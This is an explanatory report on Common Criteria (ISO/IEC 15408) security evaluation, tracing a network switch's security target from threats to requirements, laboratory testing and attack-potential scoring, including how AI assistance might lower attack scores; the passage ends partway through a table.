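# Common Criteria security evaluation as a precedent for argued security assurance

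## What the Common Criteria are and where they came from

The Common Criteria for Information Technology Security Evaluation are an international standard for checking vendors' claims about the security of their products. The standards bodies ISO and IEC publish them as ISO/IEC 15408. The products include routers, operating systems, smart card chips and office printers. An independent laboratory examines the product, and a national body reviews the laboratory's work. A product that passes receives a certificate that more than thirty countries recognise.

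Buyers need such a standard because they cannot easily check a product's security themselves. An agency that wants a firewall, the device that filters traffic between its network and the internet, can read the data sheet and try the menus. It has no practical way to inspect the source code or the origin of the random numbers behind the encryption keys. The vendor could answer questions about these, but it has a commercial interest in the answers. So the agency relies on a third party to check the product. In *SoK*, a study of how evaluations fail, former laboratory evaluator Patel (2026) points out that the resulting certificate determines what vendors can sell and to whom.

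Buyers can sensibly rely on a third party's evaluation only if they know what the evaluator examined. Much of the standard's dense vocabulary exists to specify this.

### From the Orange Book to a shared standard

The Common Criteria descend from the *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, a US military document known as the Orange Book. It grew out of work that began in 1967, when the Defense Science Board assembled a task force on the then-new problem of protecting classified information on computers that many people shared from remote terminals. The Department of Defense (1985) made the Orange Book mandatory for its own technical evaluations of systems handling classified and other sensitive data. The Orange Book sorted systems into four divisions, from D for minimal protection up to A for verified protection, with classes such as C2 inside them. Each class combined security features,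 such as access controls and audit logs, with a required amount of evidence that the features worked. The Orange Book also warned that a good rating did not permit a product's use in any particular setting. An accrediting official still had to judge the whole system in its setting, with the evaluation report as one input.

The bundles suited general-purpose operating systems that had to keep information secret. Other countries wanted something more flexible, according to *Common Criteria* (1998), a bulletin from the US standards institute NIST. France, Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom jointly wrote the *Information Technology Security Evaluation Criteria* (1991), or ITSEC. An ITSEC evaluator assessed effectiveness, meaning whether the chosen functions suited their purpose and were strong enough, separately from correctness, meaning whether the developer had built them properly.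 Canada published its own criteria in early 1993, combining the American and European approaches. The United States drafted another combination of the two at about the same time.

In June 1993 the seven organisations behind these documents agreed to merge their work. They finished version 1.0 in January 1996, ran trial evaluations with it, revised it heavily and completed version 2.0 in April 1998. ISO, which had been working towards international criteria since 1990, made the text a standard in 1999. The drafters wanted older evaluation results to keep their value, so levels 2 to 7 of the new seven-level assurance scale correspond roughly to the assurance requirements of the Orange Book's classes C2 to A1. NIST cautioned that no exact mapping exists.

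A common standard is of little use to a vendor if every country insists on repeating the evaluation. Canada, France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States therefore signed an arrangement in October 1998 to accept one another's certificates (Route Fifty, *U.S., four nations agree on security evaluation criteria*, 1998). By May 2000 the arrangement had thirteen members (NSA, *Membership in International Computer Security Arrangement Increases to Thirteen Nations*, 2000). In August 2026 the Common Criteria website listed 36 members, of which 18 issue certificates and 18 only accept them.

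The United Kingdom, a founding signatory, stopped issuing certificates in 2019. Its National Cyber Security Centre explained in a notice on Common Criteria's *News and Events* page that demand from British vendors and buyers was limited, and that evaluating individual products mattered less and less to overall security.

The arrangement also limits recognition by level. According to Common Criteria's *Certified Products*, members accept certificates at levels 1 and 2, but accept higher ones, up to level 4, only if the product conforms to a collaborative protection profile, a set of requirements that an international group of experts maintains. Members treat a level 5 certificate without such a profile as level 2.

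### The vocabulary

The table below applies the standard's basic terms to an imaginary firewall.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Target of evaluation (TOE) | The product, or part of a product, that the laboratory examines | The firewall's hardware and filtering software, without the vendor's cloud dashboard |
| Operational environment | Everything outside the target's boundary | The server room, the administrators, the cloud dashboard |
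| Security problem definition | The threats, organisational policies and assumptions from which the evaluation starts | Threat: an outsider tries to log in as administrator. Assumption: the server room keeps intruders out |
| Security target (ST) | The document stating the claims for one specific product | The vendor's statement of what version 4.2 of this firewall does |
| Protection profile (PP) | A reusable statement of security needs for a type of product | A government's requirements for every firewall it buys |
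| Security functional requirement (SFR) | A standardised statement of something the product must do | The firewall locks an account after five wrong passwords |
| Security assurance requirement (SAR) | A standardised statement of what evidence the developer supplies and what the evaluator does with it | The developer describes every interface; the evaluator tests the product against the description |
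| Evaluation assurance level (EAL) | One of seven predefined packages of assurance requirements | EAL4 demands more design evidence than EAL2 |
| Evaluated configuration | The exact version and settings that the laboratory examined | Version 4.2 with unencrypted remote login switched off |

Functional requirements describe the product's behaviour, while assurance requirements describe work that people do on the product. Two firewalls at EAL2 and EAL4 may therefore have the same functions and differ only in how thoroughly somebody checked them.

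The boundary of the target causes trouble because a target can be much smaller than the product on sale. Examples in Common Criteria (2022) include the cryptographic co-processor of a chip and a database without its usual client software. The standard requires only that nobody present the evaluation of a part as the evaluation of the whole. But catalogues of certified products often list them by product name, so a buyer has to open the security target to find the boundary. Patel describes how easily a function can fall outside it. If a security target assigns log-ins to a company directory, authentication becomes an assumption about the environment instead of a claim that the laboratory checks.

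A product with many settings may meet its requirements under only a few of them, and the instructions for the evaluated version can be much stricter than the ordinary manual.

### Who does what

According to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Common Criteria* page, the developer hires the laboratory, writes the security target and prepares the design documents, test results and user guidance that serve as evidence. The laboratory must be accredited to carry out evaluations. Its evaluators first check that the security target is complete and consistent. They then set up the product by following the developer's instructions, test it, search it for vulnerabilities and record a verdict with reasons for each task. A companion standard, the Common Evaluation Methodology (ISO/IEC 18045), defines these tasks.

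The laboratory sends its full record, the evaluation technical report, to the scheme, the body that oversees laboratories. The scheme reviews the report and, if satisfied, issues a certificate. In the United States, NIST and the National Security Agency set up the National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP) to fill this role. According to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Certified products* page, the certificate must be accompanied by the security target and a certification report, which summarises the evaluation and gives instructions for running the product securely. The evaluation technical report is not normally published, so buyers can read the claims and a summary of the evaluation, but not the laboratory's detailed reasons for its verdicts.

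Buyers take no part in an individual evaluation, but a group of them can influence it beforehand by writing a protection profile and presenting it to manufacturers. NIST imagined a consortium of banks doing this. After certification, buyers must decide whether the product fits their own situation.

### Sufficiency and correctness

Someone who owns valuable data should be able to defend a decision to expose it to risk. The general model in Common Criteria divides that defence into two propositions. The first is that the controls are *sufficient*, meaning they would counter the threats if they worked as described. The second is that the controls are *correct*, meaning they do work as described.

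A firewall might be designed to lock an account after five wrong passwords. Sufficiency concerns whether this lock and the other controls would keep out someone guessing passwords. Correctness concerns whether the device really locks the account at the fifth attempt, on every interface. Either can fail without the other. The lock might work as designed while an attacker bypasses the login page, or the planned controls might be sufficient but fail because the software miscounts the attempts.

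The security target contains the argument for sufficiency. Its author starts from the security problem definition and derives objectives, which are short, plain-language statements of what the product and its environment must each achieve. The author then translates the product's objectives into functional requirements and justifies each link. (Some security targets omit the product's objectives and derive requirements directly from the threats.) If the links are valid, a product that meets its functional requirements, in an environment that meets its own objectives, counters the threats.

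The evaluators assess correctness by working through the assurance requirements. They test the product, compare design documents with one another and, where the requirements call for it, examine the physical security of the site where the developer builds the product.

The conclusion that the threats are countered depends on three premises: the argument in the security target holds, the product meets its functional requirements, and the environment meets its objectives. The laboratory examines the first two. It accepts the third, along with the security target's assumptions, without testing, although an evaluator can object to a plainly unrealistic assumption. The drafters leave the environment unchecked because checking every control takes time and money, another evaluation may already have covered some controls, and the standard is not suited to assessing a customer's site and staff. The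 buyer has to ensure by other means that the environment meets its objectives. If a security target relies on administrators who do not act maliciously, for example, the drafters suggest that the buyer write penalties into the administrators' contracts.

The standard also treats the security problem definition as "axiomatic", meaning that the evaluation does not examine how the definition's author arrived at the list of threats. The drafters concede that the usefulness of the result depends strongly on the quality of this list. They define assurance narrowly, as grounds for confidence that the target meets its functional requirements. A higher assurance level therefore gives a buyer more reason to believe that the product meets those requirements, but no more reason to believe that it resists a threat the security target leaves out.

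### What a certificate means

According to Patel, a certificate confirms that an accredited laboratory used the common methodology to examine one version of a product, in one configuration, against the requirements in its security target, and that the scheme issuing the certificate reviewed the work. The result is pass or fail. A pass means that the evaluation satisfied every assurance requirement and therefore provides the stated level of assurance that the product meets its functional requirements.

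The certificate does not cover the next software version, other settings, or features outside the boundary, even if customers use those features most. A certified product can still have vulnerabilities. It can pass with what the standard calls residual vulnerabilities, which only an attacker stronger than the expected one could exploit. The standard also does not cover the mathematical strength of cryptographic algorithms. If an independent assessment of that strength is needed, the scheme must arrange it separately.

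The Common Criteria set out three checks for a buyer to make before relying on a certificate. The security problem in the security target has to match the buyer's own. The buyer's premises, staff and network have to meet the objectives for the environment, or be capable of meeting them. Whoever installs and runs the product has to follow the guidance that came with the evaluation. If any check fails, the buyer cannot rely on the assurance. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security adds that even a certificate that fits is only one part of a security review, alongside matters such as the vendor's reputation and country of origin.

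Certificates also become outdated. When a new flaw is found in a certified product, the developer can repair the product or rewrite the security target so that the flaw falls outside its scope. Either change may invalidate the old result, so the product must be re-evaluated to keep its assurance. Since June 2019, certificates under the recognition arrangement have moved to an archive list five years after issue, according to a Common Criteria announcement.

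### The five parts and the latest editions

Part 1 of the standard contains the concepts and definitions. Part 2 is a catalogue of functional requirements, and Part 3 is a catalogue of assurance requirements. People writing security targets and protection profiles choose requirements from both and fill in the blanks. Part 4 is a framework for writing evaluation methods for particular kinds of product. Part 5 contains ready-made packages, including the seven assurance levels.

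Parts 4 and 5 arrived with the edition of November 2022, the first major revision since 2017. That edition also added to the standard some practices that had developed outside it, including *exact conformance*, which members of the arrangement had used on trial since 2017. Under the older rule of strict conformance, a security target had to include everything in its protection profile and could add more. A looser rule, demonstrable conformance, let a vendor offer an equivalent solution. Exact conformance allows neither additions nor equivalents, and it permits choices only where the profile offers them. Products of the same type are then evaluated against nearly the same requirements, which makes their certificates easier to compare.

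The 2022 edition also formalised *evaluation activities*, instructions that adapt the general methodology to a particular technology. Many of the general criteria require expert judgement, which can vary, so more specific instructions help laboratories reach the same verdict on the same product. The edition added *multi-assurance evaluation*, which lets evaluators apply stricter assurance requirements to a sensitive part of a product, such as its key storage, while a common set applies to the whole.

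In May 2026 a new edition of Part 1, ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026), replaced the 2022 text. The main changes it lists are revised terminology, tidier rules for claiming conformance to packages and for building modular profiles, and corrections. It keeps the warning that unsuitable methods, irrelevant security properties or inappropriate products can lead to "meaningless evaluation results". Many practitioners had not yet finished moving to the 2022 edition. In March 2026 the standard's users' forum, CCUF (2026), was still reporting significant challenges in converting protection profiles and security targets to it.

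## A network device's security target: from threats to requirements

A security target has to show that a product's functions, together with its surroundings, would counter a list of threats. The easiest way to see how is to follow one threat through a real target. The *collaborative Protection Profile for Network Devices* sets common requirements for routers, switches, firewalls and similar equipment. It comes from the Network Device international Technical Community (ND iTC), a group from industry, government agencies, testing laboratories and academia. The current version, 4.0, came out in November 2025.

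The example is the security target that Cisco (2025) wrote for three series of Catalyst switches, which connect computers, printers and servers within a building or campus. Cisco finished it in August 2025, so it conforms to the previous version of the profile, 3.0e. This hardly affects the example, because both versions describe the threat in the same words and all the options Cisco chose remain available in version 4.0.

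### The threat and the assumptions around it

ND iTC lists eight threats to a network device, including attackers who pose as administrators, break weak encryption or change security settings unnoticed. In the threat called T.UPDATE_COMPROMISE, an attacker supplies a doctored version of the device's software that undermines its security functions. Owners who refuse updates to avoid this risk leave the device open to attacks on known flaws. The threat's description mentions two weaknesses in the device that an attacker could use: it may not check its updates at all, or it may check them with weak cryptography.

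The profile also contains twelve assumptions. Five of them concern only virtual devices or devices made up of several separate components. The other seven apply to an ordinary switch:

- **Physical protection.** Attackers cannot get at the hardware.
- **Limited functionality.** Administrators do not install unrelated software or use the device as a general-purpose computer.
- **No protection of passing traffic.** The device protects data that it sends or receives itself, such as logs and administrators' sessions, but not the traffic that it forwards for others.
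- **Trustworthy administrators.** They have training, follow the guidance, choose strong passwords and have no malicious intent.
- **Regular updates.** An administrator installs new software when the vendor releases it to fix known vulnerabilities.
- **Secure administrator credentials.** The computers that hold administrators' private keys protect those keys.
- **No residual information.** Administrators make sure that nobody can recover keys or passwords from discarded equipment.

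Each assumption has a matching objective for the operational environment. The objective for physical protection, for instance, is that the environment provides security appropriate to the value of the device and its data.

### The requirement and Cisco's choices

The main answer to the update threat is a functional requirement called trusted update, or FPT_TUD_EXT.1. FPT is the standard's class of requirements for protecting a product's own security functions. EXT marks an extended requirement, which the profile defines for itself instead of taking it from the standard's catalogue. Each of the requirement's three parts contains a choice for the security target's author.

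| Part of the requirement | Options in version 4.0 | Cisco's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Administrators can look up the software version now running, and also... | the most recently installed version; no other version | The most recently installed version |
| Administrators can start an update by hand, and the device also... | checks for updates automatically; installs them automatically; does neither | Neither |
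| Before installing an update, the device authenticates it with... | an X.509 certificate; a digital signature | A digital signature |

The choices follow from how the product works. Cisco's switches can install an update and activate it later, so the device may hold two versions at once, and an administrator needs to be able to see both. A choice can also add requirements. If Cisco had claimed automatic installation, version 4.0 would impose another requirement on who controls that feature. A vendor that authenticates updates with an X.509 certificate, a signed file that ties a public key to a named owner, must also meet a second update requirement and a set of rules for validating certificates.

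The last part of a security target, the TOE summary specification, describes how the product meets each requirement. Cisco describes the following process for updates:

1. Before releasing a software image, Cisco computes its SHA-512 hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file.
2. Cisco signs the image with a private key and embeds the signature in it.
3. An administrator downloads the image from Cisco's website and starts the installation.
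4. The switch uses Cisco's public key to check the signature and recover the original hash.
5. The switch computes the hash of the image itself and compares the two. If they differ, it does not install the image.

This is specific enough for a laboratory to test, for example by altering an image and trying to install it. The description does not cover how Cisco guards the private key used in the second step.

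### Four ways to tailor a requirement

Picking from a list, as Cisco did three times, is called *selection*, one of four operations the Common Criteria provide for adapting a general requirement to a particular product. In another, *assignment*, the author fills a blank with a value. Cisco used an assignment to state that administrators can set the lockout threshold for remote logins anywhere from 1 to 25 failed attempts.

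*Iteration* means using the same requirement more than once. The profile contains the requirement for cryptographic operations several times, with endings such as /Hash and /DataEncryption to tell the copies apart. *Refinement* means making a requirement's wording more specific. One requirement in the catalogue lets a user end their own session, and ND iTC replaced "user" with "Administrator". A refinement may not weaken a requirement, so a product that meets the new wording must still meet the old one in that context.

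These details can determine how much assurance a claim provides. Cisco meets the password requirement by letting administrators set the minimum length anywhere from 1 to 127 characters. It recommends at least 8, but a switch that accepts one-character passwords would still conform to the requirement as Cisco completed it. Password strength therefore depends on the assumption that administrators are trustworthy and competent, and a buyer who knows only that the switch met the requirement knows little about how strong its passwords will be.

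### Linking threats to requirements

Somebody has to explain why these requirements are enough to counter the threat. The standard allows two ways of doing this.

In the general model, the security target's author derives objectives from threats, then functional requirements from the product's objectives. Each step needs a written justification, called a rationale. The first rationale must show that achieving the objectives would counter each threat, which can mean removing it, reducing it sufficiently or limiting its effects. The second must show that a product meeting the requirements would achieve its objectives.

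The other method, *direct rationale*, omits the objectives for the product and links each threat directly to requirements, but keeps the objectives for the environment. ND iTC uses this method, so the chapter on product objectives in Cisco's target has only one sentence, stating that the profile defines none. The table compares the two methods for the update threat. The product objective in the middle column is an example of what an author might write.

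| Step | General model | Direct rationale |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | An attacker supplies a compromised update | The same |
| Objective for the product | The device installs only unaltered software from its manufacturer | None |
| Functional requirements | Trusted update (FPT_TUD_EXT.1); only administrators can start a manual update (FMT_MOF.1/ManualUpdate); administrators can manage updates (FMT_SMF.1) | The same |
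| Objectives for the environment | Administrators follow the guidance and update regularly | The same |
| What the rationale must show | The objectives counter the threat, and the requirements achieve the product's objective | The requirements and the environment's objectives together counter the threat |

In practice the rationale is often very short. For the update threat, ND iTC wrote three sentences, about sixty words in all. The first reads, "Requirements for protection of updates are set in FPT_TUD_EXT.1", and the other two name the requirements for certificates and for managing updates. None of the three gives an argument that checking a signature is enough. For the threat that security functions fail, the rationale is one line citing the self-test requirement.

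Vendors' targets add little to this. CAE, which makes a device that connects hardware panels to flight simulation software, put the rationale table for its functional requirements on page 42 of a 44-page target. Cisco copied the profile's threats and assumptions word for word, including the assumptions about virtual devices, although its switches are physical. Its target doesn't include its own mapping from threats to requirements. On the choice of assurance requirements, Cisco wrote that the profile's rationale is "deemed acceptable since the PPs themselves have been approved".

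This brevity is reasonable only if the profile contains the reasoning. Specialists can then settle the argument once for dozens of vendors, and repeating it in every target would add length without improving security. On updates, however, the profile has sixty words of cross-references. ND iTC's members may have discussed the matter at length, but a buyer cannot tell from the profile what they concluded or why.

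Leaving out the product's objectives also has a drawback, because it removes intermediate claims that a reader could question. If an author writes that the device "installs only unaltered software from its manufacturer", a critical reader may ask whether the manufacturer's own software could be malicious. A direct rationale contains no such sentence. However, an objective can easily be a paraphrase of the requirement below it, in which case it gives the reader nothing more to question.

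### How closely a target must follow its profile

The three conformance types differ in how much freedom they leave the vendor. A vendor might build a switch that refuses to install software older than the version it is running, which exceeds the trusted update requirement.

- Under *strict* conformance, the vendor may add a requirement for this feature, and the laboratory then evaluates it.
- Under *demonstrable* conformance, the vendor may even replace the trusted update requirement with its own, if it can justify the result as equivalent or more restrictive.
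- Under *exact* conformance, the vendor cannot claim the feature at all unless the profile, or an add-on module that may accompany it, already contains a suitable requirement.

ND iTC demands exact conformance. A target must contain all the mandatory requirements and any that the vendor's selections trigger. It may also iterate requirements and include the profile's optional ones. ND iTC's *Allowed-with list* names the modules that vendors may combine with the profile and rules out claims to other protection profiles. ND iTC's (2025) instructions for laboratories also forbid evaluators to carry out the profile's test activities for requirements or options that a target does not claim.

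Exact conformance makes certificates comparable, but as a result a better product may look no better on its certificate. It also fixes the security problem definition. A vendor may leave out the parts that apply only to other kinds of device, but it may not add a threat it considers important. If the ND iTC has overlooked something, every security target based on the profile has the same gap.

### What happens when a function moves into the environment

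Once an author assigns a function to the environment, no test result covers it.

One of the eight threats is an attacker who changes the device's security settings without the administrator's knowledge. To counter it, the device must record security events in an audit log and be able to send the records to an external server over an encrypted connection. ND iTC requires nothing of that server beyond support for the secure connection, because the server is outside the target of evaluation. Cisco's switches also keep records locally, but in a temporary file that overwrites its oldest entries when full, so any long-term record is on the server. If an intruder deleted that record, the administrator could lose the evidence of an attack even though every claim in Cisco's security target remained true.

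The assumption about passing traffic removes much more. A switch's main job is to carry other people's data, but the profile gives no assurance that this data is protected. Cisco notes that no functional requirement applies to the switches' routing protocols, which determine where they send traffic. Cisco also excludes the web-based management interface from the evaluated configuration, along with MACsec, a protocol that encrypts traffic on a local network. The certificate therefore covers the secure management of the switch, but very little of how it carries traffic. ND iTC answers that separate profiles and modules for particular kinds of device, such as firewalls, can cover the rest.

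### How a malicious update could still succeed

Even if a Cisco switch meets every requirement in its security target and the laboratory has made no mistakes, a malicious update could still take over the switch if any one of several other premises were false.

One premise is that only Cisco can produce a valid signature. An attacker who stole the private signing key could sign a malicious image, and the switch would correctly find the signature valid. None of the profile's twelve assumptions covers this key. The one about credentials concerns administrators' keys. The issuer of a certificate can revoke it, and the certificate rules in Cisco's target include checking a list of revoked certificates. But Cisco claims certificates only for the connection to the log server. For updates it claims a plain digital signature, so the target gives a buyer no evaluated reason to believe that a switch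 would stop trusting a stolen key.

The signature check also relies on Cisco signing only clean software. If an intruder or a dishonest employee inserted malicious code before the signing step, the image would still have a valid signature and a matching hash. Some Common Criteria evaluations include an inspection of the developer's site, but Cisco's target does not require one. Its life-cycle requirements cover labelling, the list of items under version control and procedures for handling reported flaws, so a laboratory could complete that work without checking who has access to Cisco's build servers.

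Even genuine software can be dangerous if it is old. In a note to the trusted update requirement, ND iTC explains that an "update" may be older than the software it replaces. This is useful when an owner needs to go back after a faulty release. But an attacker who persuaded an administrator to install an old image with a known vulnerability would not need to forge anything. This may or may not count as a compromised update, because nobody has altered the image, but the effect on the switch could be the same. The administrator can look up the version number, but this protection depends on them doing so.

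The last premise is that attackers cannot bypass the update process. Somebody with physical access might tamper with the hardware, and a malicious administrator could misuse legitimate privileges. The profile explicitly assumes physical protection and trustworthy administrators, and a buyer can act on these assumptions by locking the equipment room and vetting staff. But the buyer does not control the vendor's signing key and build servers, the laboratory does not examine them under these requirements, and the listed assumptions give the buyer no reason to ask about them.

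## A network device in the laboratory: how evaluators check the claims

Cisco's security target describes a switch that refuses to install an update without a valid signature. A laboratory has to check whether such a description is true. Its evaluators follow the Common Evaluation Methodology (CEM). The current profile uses the version in Common Criteria's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022). The CEM turns each assurance requirement into a series of tasks, and for network devices ND iTC replaces many of these with more specific ones. A new edition of the assurance requirements, CEN's *EN ISO/IEC 15408-3:2026* (2026), came out in May 2026, but version 4.0 of the network device profile still relies on the 2022 texts.

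### Work units and verdicts

The smallest task in the CEM is the *work unit*, and each one contains a verb with a fixed meaning. When the verb is "check", the evaluator makes a simple comparison that needs no expertise, such as confirming that a document links each functional requirement to an interface. "Examine" calls for analysis using expert judgement, for example to decide whether the test setup matches the configuration in the security target.

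Evaluators do not give a verdict on each work unit. They complete a group of work units and then give a verdict on the assurance requirement that the group supports. The simplest level of vulnerability analysis, for instance, has eleven work units but only three such verdicts. There are three possible verdicts:

- **Inconclusive.** Every verdict starts here and stays here until the evaluators reach one of the others.
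- **Pass.** The evaluators have finished the work, the product or document meets the requirement, and they can understand the evidence and have found no obvious contradictions in it.
- **Fail.** The product or document does not meet the requirement, or the evidence is incoherent or contradictory.

One fail anywhere makes the overall verdict a fail. An "obvious" contradiction is one that evaluators come across while doing the work, and Common Criteria advises them not to compare all the evidence again for every work unit. A pass therefore doesn't mean that evaluators have compared every document with every other.

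After a fail, the evaluators must write an *observation report* (OR) stating the problem, its severity, who should resolve it and by when. The developer can then correct the product or the document and try again. Patel cites a published security target whose revision history contains the entry "Expanded the TOE boundary to address certifier ORs". The evaluation technical report lists every observation report, but buyers do not see that technical report, so they cannot tell how many problems came up before the pass.

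### From the documents to a working device

The evaluators begin by checking that the security target is complete and consistent and that it includes the details ND iTC prescribes. For example, it must describe how the device obtains and authenticates updates, and what the device does when authentication succeeds or fails.

Evaluators next check the design evidence. A network device needs little of it, because ND iTC accepts the security target and the administrators' manuals as a description of the interfaces, along with some supplementary material on topics such as the source of random numbers. The profile does not require source code or internal design documents. The life-cycle checks, on labelling and version control, are similarly light.

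Evaluators then set up the device by following the vendor's manuals, which must explain how to obtain updates, tell administrators to change default passwords, and state which functions the evaluation covers. Patel, who evaluated network and server products at one US-accredited laboratory between 2019 and 2021, reports that the manuals can omit steps, list them out of order, or use outdated menu names. Some settings also disappear when the device restarts. Sometimes the evaluator can only reset the device to its factory state and start again.

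An administrator has less to work from than an evaluator, who also has the security target and the test plan. Vendors also tend to put the instructions for the evaluated configuration in a separate supplement, so an administrator can run a certified product for years without knowing that the supplement exists. If the manual is poor, the buyer can lose assurance that the laboratory established.

### Testing the update check

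In the general methodology, evaluators devise their own tests. For trusted update, ND iTC prescribes them. The steps for a device that checks digital signatures are roughly these:

1. Look up the software version now running and, if the device can install an update before activating it, the version most recently installed.
2. Obtain a genuine update by following the manual, and load it.
3. If activation is a separate step, confirm that the running version has not changed yet but the installed version has.
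4. Activate the update and confirm that both version numbers now match it.
5. Prepare three illegitimate updates: a genuine one that somebody has altered, one with no signature, and one with a properly formed signature from a key that the device does not trust.
6. Try to install each of them, and confirm that the device rejects all three and that its version information is the same as before.

A related activity has the evaluators attempt a genuine update without logging in as an administrator, which must also fail.

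Such instructions leave evaluators little discretion. Different laboratories will try the same three bad images, and a vendor can try them before the evaluation. If the device accepts even one, it fails the evaluation. In rare cases the scheme may agree to change or omit an activity, and the evaluators must then document this in the evaluation report.

But the three images include neither a genuine old release with a known vulnerability nor a malicious image signed with the vendor's stolen key. These were two of the ways an attack could succeed against a switch that met every requirement. An evaluator may still think of them during the vulnerability analysis, but the update activity does not require it.

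### Refusals and other things that are hard to test

Most security functions exist to prevent something, so evaluators spend much of their time attempting forbidden actions and checking that the device refuses them. Patel argues that a correct refusal is harder to prove than a success. Recorded traffic shows when two machines have set up an encrypted connection. But when a device rejects a wrong password over SSH, an encrypted protocol for remote logins, the recording shows only encrypted data and a closed connection, which could also result from an unrelated error. The screen does not display the password the evaluator typed either, so the scheme's reviewers have to rely partly on the evaluator's notes about the procedure.

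The update activity would catch a device that rejected every image, because the device must also accept a genuine one. But a device could reject the altered image because the file had become unreadable, without ever checking the signature. Vendors can easily remove this doubt by having the device log the reason for the rejection.

Testing also covers some requirements better than others. A network device often acts as both a server, which answers connections, and a client, which starts them. To test the server role, evaluators start the connection from their own computer, using whatever tools they need. In the client role, the device starts the connection and may give evaluators no control over the details. Patel recalls copying test tools onto the device to get round this. Other requirements concern hardware faults that nobody can cause from outside, such as a failing source of random numbers.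 For these, evaluators test a special version supplied by the vendor, which differs slightly from the product customers receive. The prescribed tests also check one requirement at a time, so they can miss faults that appear only when two functions interact.

The certificate records a pass in each case, so a buyer cannot tell which requirements the laboratory tested thoroughly and which it could barely test. This part of Patel's account is the closest to Patel's own bench work. The reasoning holds for any laboratory, but it does not show how often limited testing has let a flaw through.

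### Searching for vulnerabilities

The tests so far show whether the device does what the security target claims. Vulnerability analysis, which the standard labels AVA_VAN, concerns whether an attacker could defeat those functions anyway. It has five levels, and the network device profile uses the lowest, AVA_VAN.1. ND iTC has evaluators collect possible flaws from four sources:

- **Public databases.** The evaluators search eight of them for the product and for each hardware and software component on a list that the developer supplies.
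- **Past experience.** ND iTC keeps its own list of flaws to look for in network devices.
- **The evaluators' own ideas.** These come from the manuals, from the device's behaviour during testing, or from general knowledge.
- **Tools.** Evaluators must scan the device for open network ports. ND iTC also recommends *fuzz testing*, which means sending random inputs to provoke a fault, but does not require it.

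The evaluators then try to disprove each suspected flaw, either from the developer's information or by attempting the attack. They can ask the developer for more information, and if the developer objects, the scheme decides.

At this level, evaluators mainly look up known vulnerabilities, though Patel observes that buyers who hear of "vulnerability analysis" imagine skilled attackers spending weeks on the product. Evaluators cannot look up a component that the developer left off the component list. ND iTC also concedes that different laboratories may not find the same vulnerabilities.

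### Scoring an attack

No product resists every attacker, so evaluators need a way to decide which successful attacks matter. They score the effort that an attack requires, called its *attack potential*, by choosing a value for each of five factors and adding the values together. Common Criteria gives these points:

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time to find the flaw, develop the attack and carry it out | 0 for a day or less, 1 for up to a week, 2 for a fortnight and 4 for a month; then 7, 10, 13, 15 and 17 as the total rises month by month from two to six; 19 for anything longer |
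| Expertise in the technology | Layman 0; proficient 3; expert 6; experts in several fields 8 |
| Knowledge of the target | Public 0; restricted 3; sensitive 7; critical 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited or unnecessary 0; easy 1; moderate 4; difficult 10; none: the attack is not possible |
| Equipment | Standard 0; specialised 4; bespoke 7; several bespoke kinds 9 |

A proficient person is familiar with how this type of product handles security, while an expert also knows the underlying algorithms and protocols and how to define new attacks. The developer shares restricted knowledge under a non-disclosure agreement. Sensitive knowledge stays within particular teams, and critical knowledge with a few individuals. An easy window means less than a day's access and fewer than ten samples of the product. A moderate one means less than a month and fewer than a hundred samples, and anything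 beyond either limit is difficult. An attacker can obtain specialised equipment without undue effort, while bespoke equipment is specially made, subject to controlled distribution, or very expensive.

A total of 0 to 9 points counts as Basic attack potential, 10 to 13 as Enhanced-Basic, 14 to 19 as Moderate, 20 to 24 as High, and 25 or more as Beyond High. The total determines which AVA_VAN levels the product fails:

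| Level | How evaluators look for flaws | Attacker the product must resist | Scores at which a successful attack means a fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVA_VAN.1 | Search of public information | Basic | 0–9 |
| AVA_VAN.2 | The same, plus an unstructured analysis of design documents and manuals | Basic | 0–9 |
| AVA_VAN.3 | Focused analysis of areas that caused concern | Enhanced-Basic | 0–13 |
| AVA_VAN.4 | Methodical analysis, planned in advance | Moderate | 0–19 |
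| AVA_VAN.5 | Methodical analysis, planned in advance | High | 0–24 |

Evaluators have more evidence available at higher levels. The top three levels progressively require analysis of the product's design, architecture and implementation, according to the workshop description in *AVA_VAN in Practice* (International Common Criteria Conference, 2026).

The CEM gives the example of an attacker guessing a numeric code at a terminal. In the worst case, a user picks a four-digit code with no repeated digits and no simple sequence, which leaves 5,026 possibilities. The attacker needs 2,513 guesses on average. The terminal allows 60 an hour, so the attack takes about 42 hours. The attack scores 1 point for time and 0 for the other factors, far too few points for any level of attack resistance.

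The numbers are conventions that Common Criteria describes as "not mathematically proven" and lets schemes adjust for particular technologies. It also warns that several flaws, each hard to exploit alone, may together be easier to exploit than their separate scores suggest. Smart card evaluators have their own guide, ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2025), and score finding an attack separately from exploiting it, as a comparison in GlobalPlatform's *Attack Experts WG for CSVF* (2026) shows. The CEM's table combines the two, so an attack that takes six weeks to find but minutes to repeat on every other switch can get the same score for time as one that takes six weeks on each.

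### A worked example, with and without AI

Suppose evaluators suspect a flaw that would let an outsider change a switch's settings without logging in. They estimate that an expert would need six weeks to find the flaw and build a working attack, using public documents, an ordinary computer and one switch bought for practice. The attack itself would need a few hours' access to the victim's network.

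The attack scores 7 for taking six weeks, 6 for needing an expert, 1 for an easy window of opportunity, and 0 each for public knowledge and standard equipment. The total of 14 means it requires Moderate attack potential. The switch would fail AVA_VAN.4 or AVA_VAN.5, but it passes under the network device profile, which requires only AVA_VAN.1.

The estimates of time and expertise assume that a person does the work, and AI can now reduce both. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes an example from cryptography, an attack on HAWK, a not-yet-deployed candidate for a US digital signature standard. HAWK had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. One researcher using the AI model Claude Mythos Preview needed about 60 hours and $100,000 in usage costs to develop the attack, which effectively halved HAWK's key strength. The researcher had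 a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in the relevant branch of cryptography, and mostly helped with project management.

If a similar saving applied to the switch, the time would fall to less than a week and the expertise to proficient. The result then depends on how the evaluators classify the AI model as equipment:

| Factor | Expert without AI | AI as standard equipment | AI as specialised equipment | AI as bespoke equipment |
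|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 7 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Expertise | 6 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Knowledge of the target | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
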